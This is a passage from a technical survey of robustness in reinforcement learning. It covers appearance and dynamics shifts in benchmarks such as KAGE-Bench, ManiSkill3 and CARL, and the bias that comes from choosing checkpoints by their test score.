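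VIGOR averaged 778 across six control tasks and all seven changes. SRM, a 2022 method that removes random bands of spatial frequencies from training images, came second with 752, followed by SVEA with 726. TD-MPC2 itself averaged 599. These averages are much higher than the early scores on DMC Remastered, partly because the tests are different. Three of the seven changes affect only the lighting, which even agents from 2020 handled well. TD-MPC2's normalised score was only about 0.05 when a video replaced the whole background.

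A shorter experiment by Park and colleagues shows that scores on a fixed task can be a poor guide to this kind of robustness. After 100,000 training updates, TD-MPC2 had the best normalised score on the standard images, at about 0.80, followed by VIGOR at 0.78. On the changed images, VIGOR was clearly the best and TD-MPC2 fell to the middle of the ranking.

### When the training images resemble the test

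As with colour jitter, a good score on these tests may partly reflect how well the researchers guessed what the test would change. If an agent trains with photographs blended over its images, it has already had to pick out a robot against many thousands of natural scenes before it is tested with a video in the background. The test then resembles a Procgen test on held-out levels, which uses new samples of a kind of variation the agent saw in training.

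Hansen and Wang's results allow an estimate of how much of a gain comes from the choice of augmentation. The table shows their scores averaged over five tasks with video in the sky.

| Training | Average return |
|---|---|
| SAC with cropping only | 521 |
| SAC with photo overlays | 743 |
| SODA with photo overlays | 810 |
| SAC with random convolution | 277 |
| SODA with random convolution | 583 |

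Adding photographs to ordinary SAC raised the score by 222 points, and using SODA with the same photographs added another 67. About three-quarters of the total gain therefore came from the photographs. Changing only SODA's augmentation, from convolution to overlay, raised the score by 227 points. Hansen and Wang suggest that convolution captures fewer of the ways a video differs from the original background.

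For SCPL, Sun and colleagues used random convolution for the agents in the colour test and photo overlays for those in the two video tests. The scores of 930, 930 and 853 therefore don't come from one policy tested on all three changes. A robot's owner would usually have to choose a policy before knowing whether the walls or the view through the window will change.

Park and colleagues argue that VIGOR's robustness is "augmentation-agnostic", because it still scored well on average when they replaced overlays with convolution or SRM's frequency masking. Their detailed results don't fully support this. With convolution, VIGOR remained competitive on colour changes but did much worse on video backgrounds. The average partly hides this dependence on the choice of augmentation, because most of the seven kinds of change it covers involve colour or light.

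Even the random crop, which most methods use by default, can resemble the change being tested. Grigsby and Qi tested an agent that learned by reconstructing its images and never trained on cropped or shifted ones. When the camera moved, its return on walker-walk fell from 644 to 146. The return of CURL, which trains the encoder to match different crops of the same image, fell only from 623 to 533. Grigsby and Qi suggest that CURL's return fell less because a crop looks much like a small camera movement.

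How a method uses the altered images matters, as well as how closely they resemble the test. SODA with photo overlays averaged 826 on strong colour changes, against 568 for SAC with cropping, although a blended photograph looks nothing like a recoloured robot. In a separate experiment, Hansen and Wang trained a simulated arm to push a cube to a target and then tested it with new colours, textures, lighting and camera positions. An agent trained on randomised colours from the test distribution scored 7.8, while SODA with overlays scored 18.0. Random convolution, which should suit a test of colours, gave SODA a score of only 1.4, below the 7.2 of an agent with no strong augmentation.

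There is also a good case for designing training around the changes expected at test time. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) recommends choosing augmentations from prior knowledge of what will vary, and uses DMControl-GB as its example. An engineer who knows that a factory's walls don't affect the job should use that knowledge in training. If the aim is a robot that works in that factory, a policy that ignores the walls because its training was designed that way is as good as one that learned to ignore them without that help.

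This reply is right, but the score shows only that the training method can build in an invariance its designer chose. To show that the method tends to find what matters in an image, researchers would need to choose one augmentation before seeing the tests, use it for all of them, and include tests with changes the augmentation doesn't imitate. Comparing methods that use the same augmentation would also separate the effect of the learning method from the effect of the designer's choice of augmentation. The designer can also choose the wrong invariance, as ignoring colour would be in MAGICAL's MatchRegions task.

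To avoid choosing image alterations, Zelezetsky and colleagues train the policy on slightly altered representations instead. Their method finds the directions in which the representation varies most during training and adds random noise along them, with more noise where the variation is larger. In four of five Procgen games, it beat a method that augments the images, and it also improved results on robot tasks with changed visuals. The method assumes that a new appearance will mostly move the representation along the same directions as in training. This was largely true in their tests, but for a large pretrained encoder they confirmed it only under mild to moderate changes.

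### Robot manipulation

In walking tasks, the robot fills the middle of the image and is all the agent has to look at. In robot-arm tasks, the agent has to find a particular object, often a small one, and tell it apart from the table and the goal. RL-ViGen, a benchmark from 2023, extended appearance tests to robot-arm tasks. Park and colleagues follow its protocol on four tasks with a simulated arm: opening a door, fitting a nut onto a peg, putting a peg in a hole, and lifting a cube. The agents train in a clean scene, and each test scene combines several changes.

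VIGOR averaged 132 on these tasks, 44% more than the next best method, SRM, which averaged 92. The other methods scored between 40 and 83. However, VIGOR averaged only 35 for lifting and 16 for fitting the nut. On the door and peg-in-hole tasks together, its score fell from 332 in the easy scenes to 237 in the hard ones and 146 in the most extreme. Several features change at once, so these results don't show which one caused the drop.

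*SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025) tests the changes separately on eight tasks in ManiSkill3, a robot simulator, with up to twelve kinds of change per task. These affect the camera, the lighting, and the colour or texture of the table, the background, the object the robot moves and, in some tasks, a second object such as a bowl. Easy versions stay close to the original scene, medium ones change it substantially, and hard ones also make objects easy to confuse.

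SegDAC uses pretrained vision models to divide each image into objects and gives the policy a separate vector for each one. It trains without image augmentation, but it still relies on prior knowledge about what matters in an image. The vision models have learned from other images, and the researchers specify what to detect with a short list of words, such as "robot", "cube" and "background".

Brown and Berseth report that SegDAC's typical return was 15% above earlier methods on the easy tests, 66% on the medium ones and 88% on the hard ones. The next table shows three hard tests, with returns on a scale from 0 to 1 and the change from the original scene in brackets. DrQ-v2 is a standard method that uses random shifts, and SAM-G, like SegDAC, uses a pretrained model to pick out objects.

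| Task and change | DrQ-v2 | SAM-G | SegDAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushCube, table colour | 0.04 (−91%) | 0.40 (−21%) | 0.60 (+33%) |
| PushCube, cube texture | 0.02 (−95%) | 0.23 (−54%) | 0.45 (0%) |
| PickCube, table colour | 0.00 (−99%) | 0.09 (−11%) | 0.11 (−68%) |

Like the generalisation gap, the percentages can mislead if read alone. In PickCube, SAM-G seems far more robust than SegDAC, but its score started at about 0.10 and could not fall far. SegDAC started at about 0.34 and still scored slightly higher than SAM-G after the change. In PushCube, SegDAC did better with the new table colour than with the original, so a change of appearance doesn't always make a task harder.

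Rotated cameras remain difficult for VIGOR, as new camera angles were for the vision-language-action model in *ΔWAM*. A policy can learn to ignore the background, but when the camera moves, it has to work out where things are from the new view. Park and colleagues think solving this will require representations that take account of geometry.

### When a new look changes the task

Some of the hard ManiSkill3 tests give the object a texture that resembles the goal, or give the table the same colour as the cube. These are appearance shifts by the usual definition, but they test perception only if the new image still contains the information the policy needs. If a cube blends into the table completely, two different cube positions can produce the same image. The two positions require different actions, so no policy could choose correctly in both cases from that image alone. A low score would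 then reflect a limit of the test, regardless of what the policy had learned.

The policy learns which object to push, and where to push it, from how things look during training, since it is given no explicit rule. Giving the cube the goal's pattern may therefore change the only evidence the policy had for telling the two apart. This change is closer to MAGICAL's Colour variant in MatchRegions than to a new picture on the wall.

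Experiments can partly settle whether a test has become unfair. SegDAC's return in PushCube was practically the same with and without the confusing texture, so the altered images must still have contained enough information for the task, at least with SegDAC's pretrained vision models. Where every method fails, training a new policy directly on the altered images would help show whether the task is still possible. Brown and Berseth describe the hard tests as stress tests of perception, and they report a separate score for each change, so readers can exclude the doubtful cases.

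Other tests change the physics along with the image. Sun and colleagues trained agents to drive in CARLA, a driving simulator, in clear weather at noon, then tested them in weather that included rain and slippery roads. Agents trained with SCPL drove 69% farther on average than those trained with the next best method before a collision or the end of the episode. Either poor vision or poor grip could cause a crash in these tests, but the individual scores suggest that the light mattered more. On a wet road, SGQN's average distance fell from 473 at noon to 39 at sunset, and SCPL's fell from 564 to 271.

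## Changing one visual factor at a time: KAGE-Bench

The CARLA driving tests and Procgen's held-out levels each change several things at once. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepannov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a simple platform game whose appearance can be altered one part at a time while the physics and rewards stay the same.

### The game and its 34 pairs

The agent controls a character that runs to the right over uneven ground. It sees one 128-by-128 colour image at a time and chooses among eight combinations of left, right and jump. Every episode lasts 500 steps. A perfect run covers about 500 units, and an episode counts as a success if the character covers at least 490.

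The agent earns 0.2 for each unit of new ground. It loses 0.1 on every step, another 10 if it presses jump and another 5 if the character doesn't move horizontally. Even a very good run therefore has a slightly negative return. For example, covering 500 units in 500 steps and pressing jump on six of them gives 100 − 50 − 60 = −10, which is about what the best trained agents score.

The game has 93 adjustable settings. Some control the physics, but Cherepanov and colleagues hold those constant and use the visual settings to build 34 pairs, each with one appearance for training and another for testing.

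| Group | Pairs | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent appearance | 5 | A teal circle becomes a pink circle |
| Background | 10 | Black becomes purple |
| Distractors | 6 | Moving shapes that look like the character appear |
| Lighting effects | 3 | Four lights appear |
| Filters | 9 | The whole image loses its colour |
| Layout | 1 | Cyan platforms become red |

The layout group changes only the platforms' colour, unlike MAGICAL's Layout variant, which moves objects. Each pair is supposed to change a single setting, but one pair replaces a teal circle with a pink line, changing both shape and colour.

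For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten agents for 25 million steps with PPO and a standard network with three convolutional layers. The simulator can run up to 33 million steps per second on one GPU, but training and testing all 340 agents took about 500 GPU-hours.

### The induced state policy

A pixel policy chooses its actions from images, but the game's physics depend only on the state and the action. Cherepannov and colleagues therefore describe a policy by how often it takes each action in a given state, averaged over the images that the state can produce:

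π_c(a | s) = Σ_o O_c(o | s) π(a | o)

Here c is the visual setting, O_c(o | s) is the probability that the game draws state s as image o, and π(a | o) is the probability that the pixel policy takes action a given that image. KAGE-Bench calls π_c the induced state policy.

Suppose a game has only two states, flat ground and a gap. The character should run on flat ground and jump at a gap. The game can draw either state with a dark or a bright background, and a trained policy jumps with these probabilities:

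| State | Dark image | Bright image |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gap | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In training, every image is dark, so the induced state policy jumps with probability 0.1 on flat ground and 0.9 at a gap. In the test, each image is equally likely to be dark or bright, and the probabilities become

flat ground: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3

gap: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

The same network now chooses the right action 70% of the time instead of 90%. If each episode contains one stretch of flat ground and one gap, with a reward of 1 for each right action, the expected return falls from 1.8 to 1.4. A policy that read the state directly and jumped with probability 0.3 on flat ground and 0.7 at the gap would also average 1.4.

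Cherepannov and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds in general for policies without memory:

J(π, c) = J(π_c)

The left side is the pixel policy's expected return under visual setting c. The right side is the induced state policy's expected return in the underlying task, which has no images. Subtracting the equation for the test setting from the one for the training setting gives

J(π, train) − J(π, test) = J(π_train) − J(π_test)

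An appearance gap is therefore exactly the difference in performance between two state policies in the same task.

The proof starts with a single step of the game. The game samples an image based on the state, the policy samples an action based on the image, and the physics determine the next state from the old state and the action. Averaging over the images gives the action probabilities π_c. Since the image affects the next state only through the action, sampling the action directly from π_c leaves the probabilities of the next state unchanged. Repeating this argument from the starting state onwards shows that each sequence of states and actions has the same probability with either method. The return, the distance covered and whether the run succeeds depend only on that sequence, so the result applies to all three.

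The restriction to policies without memory matters because a policy that remembers earlier images may act differently on two visits to the same state, which an average over the current image would not capture. The PPO agents in KAGE-Bench see a single image, so they meet the condition. Agents that use frame stacking meet it only if one redefines the state to include the last few states.

The proof also assumes that the game samples each image independently given the state. This is true of the colour-jitter and noise filters, which change at every step, but the game picks some backgrounds only once per episode. In the two-state example, suppose success requires the right action in both states. If the background can change at every step, the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If one background lasts for the whole episode, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in dark episodes and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25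 in bright ones, which averages 0.53. The theorem still applies to each background separately, so the difference between training and test scores comes entirely from the change in appearance.

The theorem does not explain why the network responds differently to the new images, or show whether those images still contain the information the policy needs. In one test, seven moving objects have the same shape and colour as the character, so even a person might lose track of which one to steer.

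### Which changes did most harm

The table gives the average results for each group, with success as a proportion of episodes. For each run, Cherepannov and colleagues took the highest value each measure reached during training.

| Group | Success, training | Success, test | Distance, training | Distance, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 0.83 | 0.11 | 431.2 | 380.6 |
| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 | 426.3 | 337.7 |
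| Layout | 0.86 | 0.32 | 452.3 | 434.1 |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 | 463.4 | 322.7 |
| Distractors | 0.81 | 0.56 | 413.5 | 397.0 |
| Agent appearance | 0.76 | 0.60 | 396.5 | 386.9 |

Average training success is below 1 largely because some runs never learned the game. In the colour-jitter pair, for example, it was 0.80 with a standard error of 0.13, which is what eight perfect runs and two complete failures would give.

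The background average of 0.42 is misleading, because no pair scored close to it. Five of the ten pairs had test success of 0.07 or less, and the other five had 0.65 or more. The agents in the five low-scoring pairs had all trained on a plain black background. Cherepannov and colleagues found that these agents succeeded in only 1% of episodes with purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, while agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds succeeded in 65% of episodes with the same three colours.

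Cherepannov and colleagues conclude that more variety in training reduces the gap. However, agents trained with just one background picture succeeded in 94% of episodes with that picture and 85% with a different one. This is probably because the picture scrolls as the character runs, so the agent sees the character and platforms against changing pixels. A black background never changes, so the network gets no practice at ignoring it.

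### Distance, return and success

In several pairs, agents covered nearly as much ground as before but almost stopped succeeding.

| Change in the test | Distance, training | Distance, test | Success, training | Success, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | 407.2 | 421.1 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Darkened edges | 416.1 | 407.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Red platforms | 452.3 | 434.1 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Indigo circles in motion | 498.5 | 479.2 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
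| No colour | 498.9 | 435.8 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

This is possible because the success rule is strict. The character moves about one unit per step, so it can waste only about ten of its 500 steps. A character that hesitates for 20 steps covers 96% of the distance and still fails, so a fall in success from 1.00 to 0.02 doesn't mean that the character stood still or kept running into walls. Cherepanov and colleagues say they didn't tune the threshold to exaggerate the gaps, but a lower threshold would probably have made many of them smaller.

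With colour jitter, the average distance even rose, to 421 units. If the eight successful runs covered about 500 units each in training, the two failed runs averaged only about 36. Even if those eight did as well in the test, the failed runs would have needed to average more than 100. Jitter may have helped the failed runs by changing the image at every step, so that an agent stuck in one place eventually tried something else.

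Return can also understate a failure. With red platforms, success fell by more than half, but average return fell only from −119 to −280, still far above the −3,892 that a random policy scores. Return also depends heavily on jumping, because the penalty for one step of jumping cancels the reward for 50 units of new ground.

Success rates have a different weakness, which is that a policy can often succeed without using the image. Cherepanov and colleagues tested a blind policy that presses right and jump at every step, and it succeeded in 59% of episodes. That is higher than the trained agents' average test success in every group except agent appearance, where they averaged 60%.

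The blind policy's return, however, was −5,000, worse than that of random actions, because it incurred the jump penalty 500 times. Yet it usually finished, and its success rate was higher than that of most of the trained agents tested. Cherepannov and colleagues recommend reading the two measures together. The agents trained on three background pictures, for example, succeeded in 98% of episodes with a new picture and had an average return of −35, so they can't have been running and jumping blindly.

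### Augmentation and contrastive learning

Cherepanov and colleagues also tested several robustness methods on eight of the hardest pairs. The most successful was PPO with cutout colour, which covers random patches of the training images with random colours. All its runs learned the game, with a training success of 1.00 on every pair. The table compares test success on six of these pairs.

| Change in the test | Plain PPO | PPO with cutout colour |
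|---|---|---|
| Seven shapes like the character | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Four lights | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Maximum brightness | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Light in the centre of the image | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Hues rotated by 180 degrees | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Red platforms | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Cutout colour helped on seven of the eight pairs, all except red platforms. Perhaps the agents learned from the coloured patches to rely on cyan to tell a platform from a patch. All the scores in the table are still far below the blind policy's 0.59.

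Four other methods barely learned the game, with a training success of about 0.01. They were PPO with random cropping and resizing, SVEA, CURL (which learns by contrasting different crops), and DrQ (which averages its estimates of future reward over randomly shifted images). Cherepannov and colleagues think moving or resizing the image hides the exact screen positions that an agent needs to time its jumps.

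The two PPO results support this explanation because the algorithm was the same and only the augmentation differed. The evidence is weaker for CURL, DrQ and SVEA, which also use different learning algorithms and ran through separate software. Their failure also provides little evidence about visual generalisation, because these agents never learned the game and so had no skill to transfer.

### Pairs chosen after a pilot

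Cherepannov and colleagues chose the 34 pairs after a pilot that tested many visual settings with the same kind of PPO agent. They selected pairs with a range of gaps, including some easy ones to check that the agents could play. The benchmark is therefore useful for finding weaknesses in PPO, but its group averages depend heavily on which pairs they kept.

The groups also differ in how strong their changes are. Several filters use extreme settings. The hue rotation is 180 degrees, the largest possible, brightness is at its maximum, and the darkened edges have a strength of 10, although the software's expected range is about 0 to 1. Recolouring a small character changes the image much less. The results therefore don't show that filters are inherently harder than changes to the character's appearance, and Cherepannov and colleagues warn against treating the order of the groups as a universal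 ranking.

A further problem with the layout group is that its average comes from a single pair. The group summary gives a standard error of zero only because there were no other pairs to compare. Across the ten runs, the standard error of that pair's test success was 0.08.

Choosing pairs because PPO fails on them can also make another method look better than it is. A method that is no better overall may have different weaknesses, so it will tend to do better than PPO on PPO's worst pairs. This may partly explain cutout colour's seven improvements out of eight. A fairer comparison would use all 34 pairs, or new ones chosen without reference to either method.

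### Choosing a checkpoint by its test score

Cherepannov and colleagues tested each agent about every 4.9 million steps, which gives roughly five checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) per run. They played 128 episodes at each checkpoint with both the training and the test appearance, and reported the highest score for each measure.

Taking the highest of several noisy scores overestimates performance. Suppose that an agent's true test success is 0.10 at all five checkpoints. With 128 episodes, each estimate has a standard error of

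√(0.1 × 0.9 / 128) ≈ 0.027

The highest of five such estimates is on average about 1.16 standard errors too high, so the reported success would be about 0.13.

Real changes during training can have a larger effect. If the true test success at the five checkpoints is 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the reported score will be about 0.5, although the finished agent succeeds only 10% of the time. Someone with only the training images might be unable to tell that the fourth checkpoint was the best. Choosing it requires the test images, so the score is no longer a strict measure of zero-shot performance.

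Cherepannov and colleagues chose the maximum because they wanted to know whether a method could in principle overcome a given change, and because test performance can peak at different times in different runs. The maximum gives an upper limit on the transfer that a method achieved and avoids an arbitrary choice of checkpoint. This is reasonable for their question, and it makes the failures more convincing, since even the best checkpoints averaged only 0.11 with new filters. However, it also makes the high scores weaker evidence of how a finished agent would perform.

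Each measure's maximum can also come from a different checkpoint, so the distance and the success in the tables may not belong to the same network. The contrast between them still holds, because an agent's success at the checkpoint where it ran farthest can't have exceeded its maximum success.

Comparisons between methods are more vulnerable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) reports that each of CURL's published Atari scores was the highest of ten evaluations during training. When scored the same way, DER, the older method that served as CURL's baseline, scored far higher than CURL's published results.

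*BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, compares each run's best checkpoint, out of about 20, with the average of the last five. Across four methods, the best checkpoints scored 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points higher on average. On one task, closing a dishwasher, switching between these scores changes which of two methods looks better.

| Method | Success at best checkpoint | Success over last five |
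|---|---|---|
| DEAS, an offline reinforcement-learning method | 97.0% | 27.2% |
| Diffusion Policy, an imitation method | 60.3% | 50.9% |

Part of the difference is a real decline late in training. *BiGym 2.0* averages the last five checkpoints for its main results because that rule is fixed in advance. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) had proposed a similar rule for Atari, averaging the last episodes of training. Unstable methods get low scores under that rule.

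A fixed rule for choosing a policy may still miss a good one from earlier in training. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that both the final policy and the best of those tested periodically can differ considerably from the best policy produced during training. They recommend choosing the policy in a separate validation stage with limited compute.

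For a test of new appearances, the validation images matter as well as the number of episodes. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a remedy for a similar bias in tuning: choose the best setting, then run it again for a fresh estimate. Replaying the chosen checkpoint would likewise correct the 0.13 in the first example to about 0.10, but it would still give about 0.5 in the second, because the test images had already guided the choice. To avoid this, a researcher needs one appearance for choosing the checkpoint and another for the final score. KAGE-Bench already allows this. For example, a researcher could train agents on the black background, choose a checkpoint by its success on purple, and report its success on the background pictures.

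## Changed friction, motors and other dynamics

Dynamics tests change the physics, which KAGE-Bench keeps constant while changing the images. A robot with weak motors may look exactly like one with strong motors, so a policy can't distinguish them from a single image and has to rely on how the robot moves.

### Building a dynamics test

The designer chooses physical parameters, such as friction, mass or motor strength, and sets one range of values for training and another for testing. The simulator draws new values for each episode and doesn't reveal them to the policy. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) built three versions of each of six tasks this way in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents received state variables, such as joint angles and speeds, instead of images. The table shows the settings for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner like the one in cheetah-run.

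| Parameter | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.50 to 0.70, or 1.10 to 1.30 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750, or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

For an agent trained on the Random version, new Random values test interpolation and the Extreme version tests extrapolation. The Extreme version puts all three parameters outside the training range at once, so it doesn't test cases like familiar friction with unfamiliar motor power. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) adds a mixed test for such cases, with one parameter inside its training range and the other outside.

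Values further from the training range aren't always harder. In MountainCar, PPO agents succeeded 84% of the time on the interpolation test and 90% on the extrapolation test. Packer and colleagues traced this to the many extreme settings that give the car a strong engine, which pushes it uphill in a few steps. In *PiHand* (2026), a study of simulated hands that pick up objects, higher friction made grasping easier for every method.

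A heavier torso changes how much energy a robot uses, and some reward functions penalise energy use, so the return can fall even if the robot walks just as far. Packer and colleagues therefore measured success rates rather than return. In HalfCheetah, for example, an episode succeeds if the robot covers 20 metres.

### Tolerating a change or adapting to it

A policy can pass a dynamics test in two quite different ways. Suppose that a robot on a straight track starts at position x = 0 and has to reach a goal at 10. Each action a moves it according to

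x becomes x + g·a

where g is the motor gain. In training g is 1, so a policy could learn to take ten steps of size 1. If g falls to 0.8, the same ten steps take the robot only to 8.

A policy that uses feedback looks at the current position and chooses a = 10 − x. The remaining error is 10 − x, and after one step it becomes

10 − (x + g(10 − x)) = (1 − g)(10 − x)

Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − g. With g at 0.8, the error falls from 10 to 2, then 0.4, then 0.08. If g is between 1 and 2, the robot overshoots but still closes in on the goal. If g is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last.

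Another policy could estimate g by taking a trial step of size 1 and measuring how far the robot moves, which is g. It then chooses a = (10 − x)/g, which lands the robot exactly on the goal. The table compares how far each policy ends from the goal.

| Motor gain | Ten fixed steps | Feedback, after three steps | Estimating g, after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 0 |
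| 2.5 | 15 | 33.75 | 0 |

The feedback policy tolerates the change, while the policy that estimates g adapts to it. The feedback policy contains no estimate of g, since its action at x = 5 is 5 whatever the gain is. Yet if the test draws g from 0.5 to 1.5 and checks only whether the robot is near the goal after ten steps, this policy passes every time. A policy can therefore pass a dynamics test without representing the dynamics. A policy that acts from images must still represent the robot's position, because the feedback rule depends on x.

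A score that rewards speed would favour the adaptive policy. At x = 5, the best action is 5 when g is 1 but 6.25 when g is 0.8, so no rule based on position alone is best in both cases. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that a policy given only the state can be optimal in two contexts unless some state reachable in both has different best actions. A test rewards adaptation only if such states exist and a compromise action in them lowers the score.

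The score alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of policy, but a researcher could do so by bringing the robot to the same position under two different gains and comparing the next actions.

### Results from state variables

Packer and colleagues compared two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two methods designed for changing environments, EPOpt and RL². EPOpt is meant to train a policy that tolerates changes. After an initial period, it trains only on the 10% of episodes with the lowest rewards, which usually come from the hardest settings. RL² is instead meant to adapt to changes, using a network with memory that also receives its previous action and reward. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks.

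| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| RL² with A2C | 46% | 46% | 34% |
| RL² with PPO | 22% | 30% | 21% |

The first three rows come from networks without memory, which choose each action from the current state alone. They had almost no means of inferring a hidden parameter, but A2C did about as well with random physics as with the default. This is strong evidence that policies can pass an interpolation test by behaving in ways that work across a range of physics, without identifying the parameters. Videos suggest that HalfCheetah agents trained on varied physics did this by leaning forward and taking short, stiff strides, which made them slower but helped them stay up after a violent leap.

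RL² often failed to learn even the default task, so we can't conclude from its low scores that adaptation is a bad strategy. RL² with A2C did learn Pendulum, where it succeeded in nearly 100% of interpolation episodes and scored 82% on extrapolation. Plain A2C, which has no memory, scored 90% on extrapolation, so the ability to adapt brought no visible benefit there.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to travel 20 metres, PPO's success rate fell from 86% on the default version to 40% on interpolation and 10% on extrapolation. EPOpt raised the last two figures to 81% and 21%, although its results varied widely between runs. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three tests, and in two of them the agent trained only on the default physics, so the score reflects narrow training as well as the difficulty of extreme values.

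CARL, a library by Benjamins and colleagues, makes such tests easier to set up by letting researchers adjust 145 features across well-known tasks. Almost all of these features affect the dynamics. Most of the tasks supply state variables, and only two, a racing game and a version of *Super Mario*, supply images alone.

In one experiment, an agent trained on the default version of Pendulum was tested with each feature multiplied by values from 0.1 to 2.2. The agent coped well with changes to the starting angle and speed but poorly with changes to gravity or the pendulum's length. Its performance changed gradually with length, but the task abruptly became easier once the maximum speed reached about 0.7 times the default. A test at only one or two values could easily miss such a threshold.

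To allow for settings that are harder for any policy, Benjamins and colleagues compare each policy with the best possible one for the same context:

optimality gap = average over contexts of (best possible return − the policy's return)

Suppose a policy scores 900 with normal motors and 650 with weak ones, and the best possible policy for weak motors scores 700. The generalisation gap is 250 points, but the optimality gap with weak motors is only 50, because no policy could recover the other 200 points.

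Benjamins and colleagues trained one general agent on 64 pole lengths in CartPole, a task in which a cart must keep a pole balanced. To estimate the best return, they trained a separate specialist for each length. The general agent completed about 40% fewer episodes than the specialists, even though it had practised on every length. An apparent failure to generalise may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of learning one policy for many kinds of physics.

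They also tested whether giving agents the hidden value as an extra input improves performance. A simulated walker learned faster and reached a higher return when given the viscosity of its surroundings. In Pendulum, giving the agent the length made no meaningful difference to the average.

### Results from images

In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) ran the same dynamics tests with state variables and with images. They used Dreamer, which learns a model of the environment and trains its policy inside that model. Dreamer keeps a memory of earlier observations and actions, so it can in principle adapt. The agents trained on 100 values of a parameter without being told which one applied. A score of 1 means an agent performed as well as a specialist trained at or near the test value, and 0 means it performed the same as random actions.

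| Task and parameter | State variables, inside range | State variables, outside range | Images, inside range | Images, outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, gravity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CartPole, pole length | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Walker, gravity | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Walker, motor strength | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The score of 0.17 probably reflects a failure of perception. A longer pole changes the image as well as the physics, and agents given state variables handled the same lengths almost perfectly. When Prasanna and colleagues gave one version of the model an image of an unusually long pole to reconstruct, the output showed the longest pole from its training range. Changing pole length is therefore a poor way to isolate how image-based agents handle new dynamics. Changing gravity or motor strength doesn't alter the system's appearance,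 and for the walker the results with images and state variables were similar.

Agents trained from images on only the default motor strength scored 0.96 inside the range, the same as agents trained with varied motors. The default-only agents had no reason to learn to infer motor strength, since it never varied in their training, so they most likely succeeded because their behaviour tolerated the changes. Outside the range, training with varied motors raised the score from 0.46 to 0.57.

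Even agents that received the true motor strength as input scored only 0.62 or 0.64 outside the range, depending on how the network used it. Most of the shortfall must therefore have a cause other than the lack of this input. For example, an agent may not have learned to walk with unusually weak motors, even when it receives their strength.

Röder and colleagues added a separate network to Dreamer to infer the hidden parameters. It turns a window of recent observations and actions into a short vector z, and a second network uses z to predict the next observation. Training reduces the average of

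‖o′ − f(o, a, z)‖²

where o is the current observation, a is the action, o′ is the next observation and f is the prediction. In the motor example, a prediction of x + z·a has a squared error of (g − z)²a², which is smallest when z equals g. If a is zero, the error is zero for every z, so a robot that never moves learns nothing about its motors.

The method was tested on ball-in-cup with varied gravity and string length. Gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 in training, and the extrapolation test went as low as 0.98 and as high as 19.6. Inside the training range, every method scored between 0.92 and 0.95. Outside it, the new method scored 0.27 from images, nearly double the score of about 0.14 for ordinary Dreamer with the same varied training. That is still low, though some of these settings may be hard for any policy.

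The new method also beat two versions of Dreamer that scored 0.19 and 0.24 despite receiving the true gravity and string length. Röder and colleagues suggest that those agents overfitted to the exact values from training. On the walker, however, one of the versions given the true values did best from images, scoring 0.78 against 0.76.

Röder and colleagues found more direct evidence that z carries information about the physics. When they changed one number in z but kept the starting image the same, the model predicted a ball that swung faster on a shorter string. That number combined gravity and string length, so the network had not learned a separate measure of each.

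### MAGICAL's Dynamics variant

MAGICAL's Dynamics variant tests image-based policies under slightly changed friction and motor strength. The table shows the average scores, from Toyer and colleagues' appendix, for policies trained on one task at a time.

| Task | Cloning, demonstration variant | Cloning, Dynamics | GAIL, demonstration variant | GAIL, Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
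| MoveToRegion | 0.89 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MatchRegions | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| MakeLine | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| FindDupe | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| FixColour | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| ClusterColour | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| ClusterShape | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

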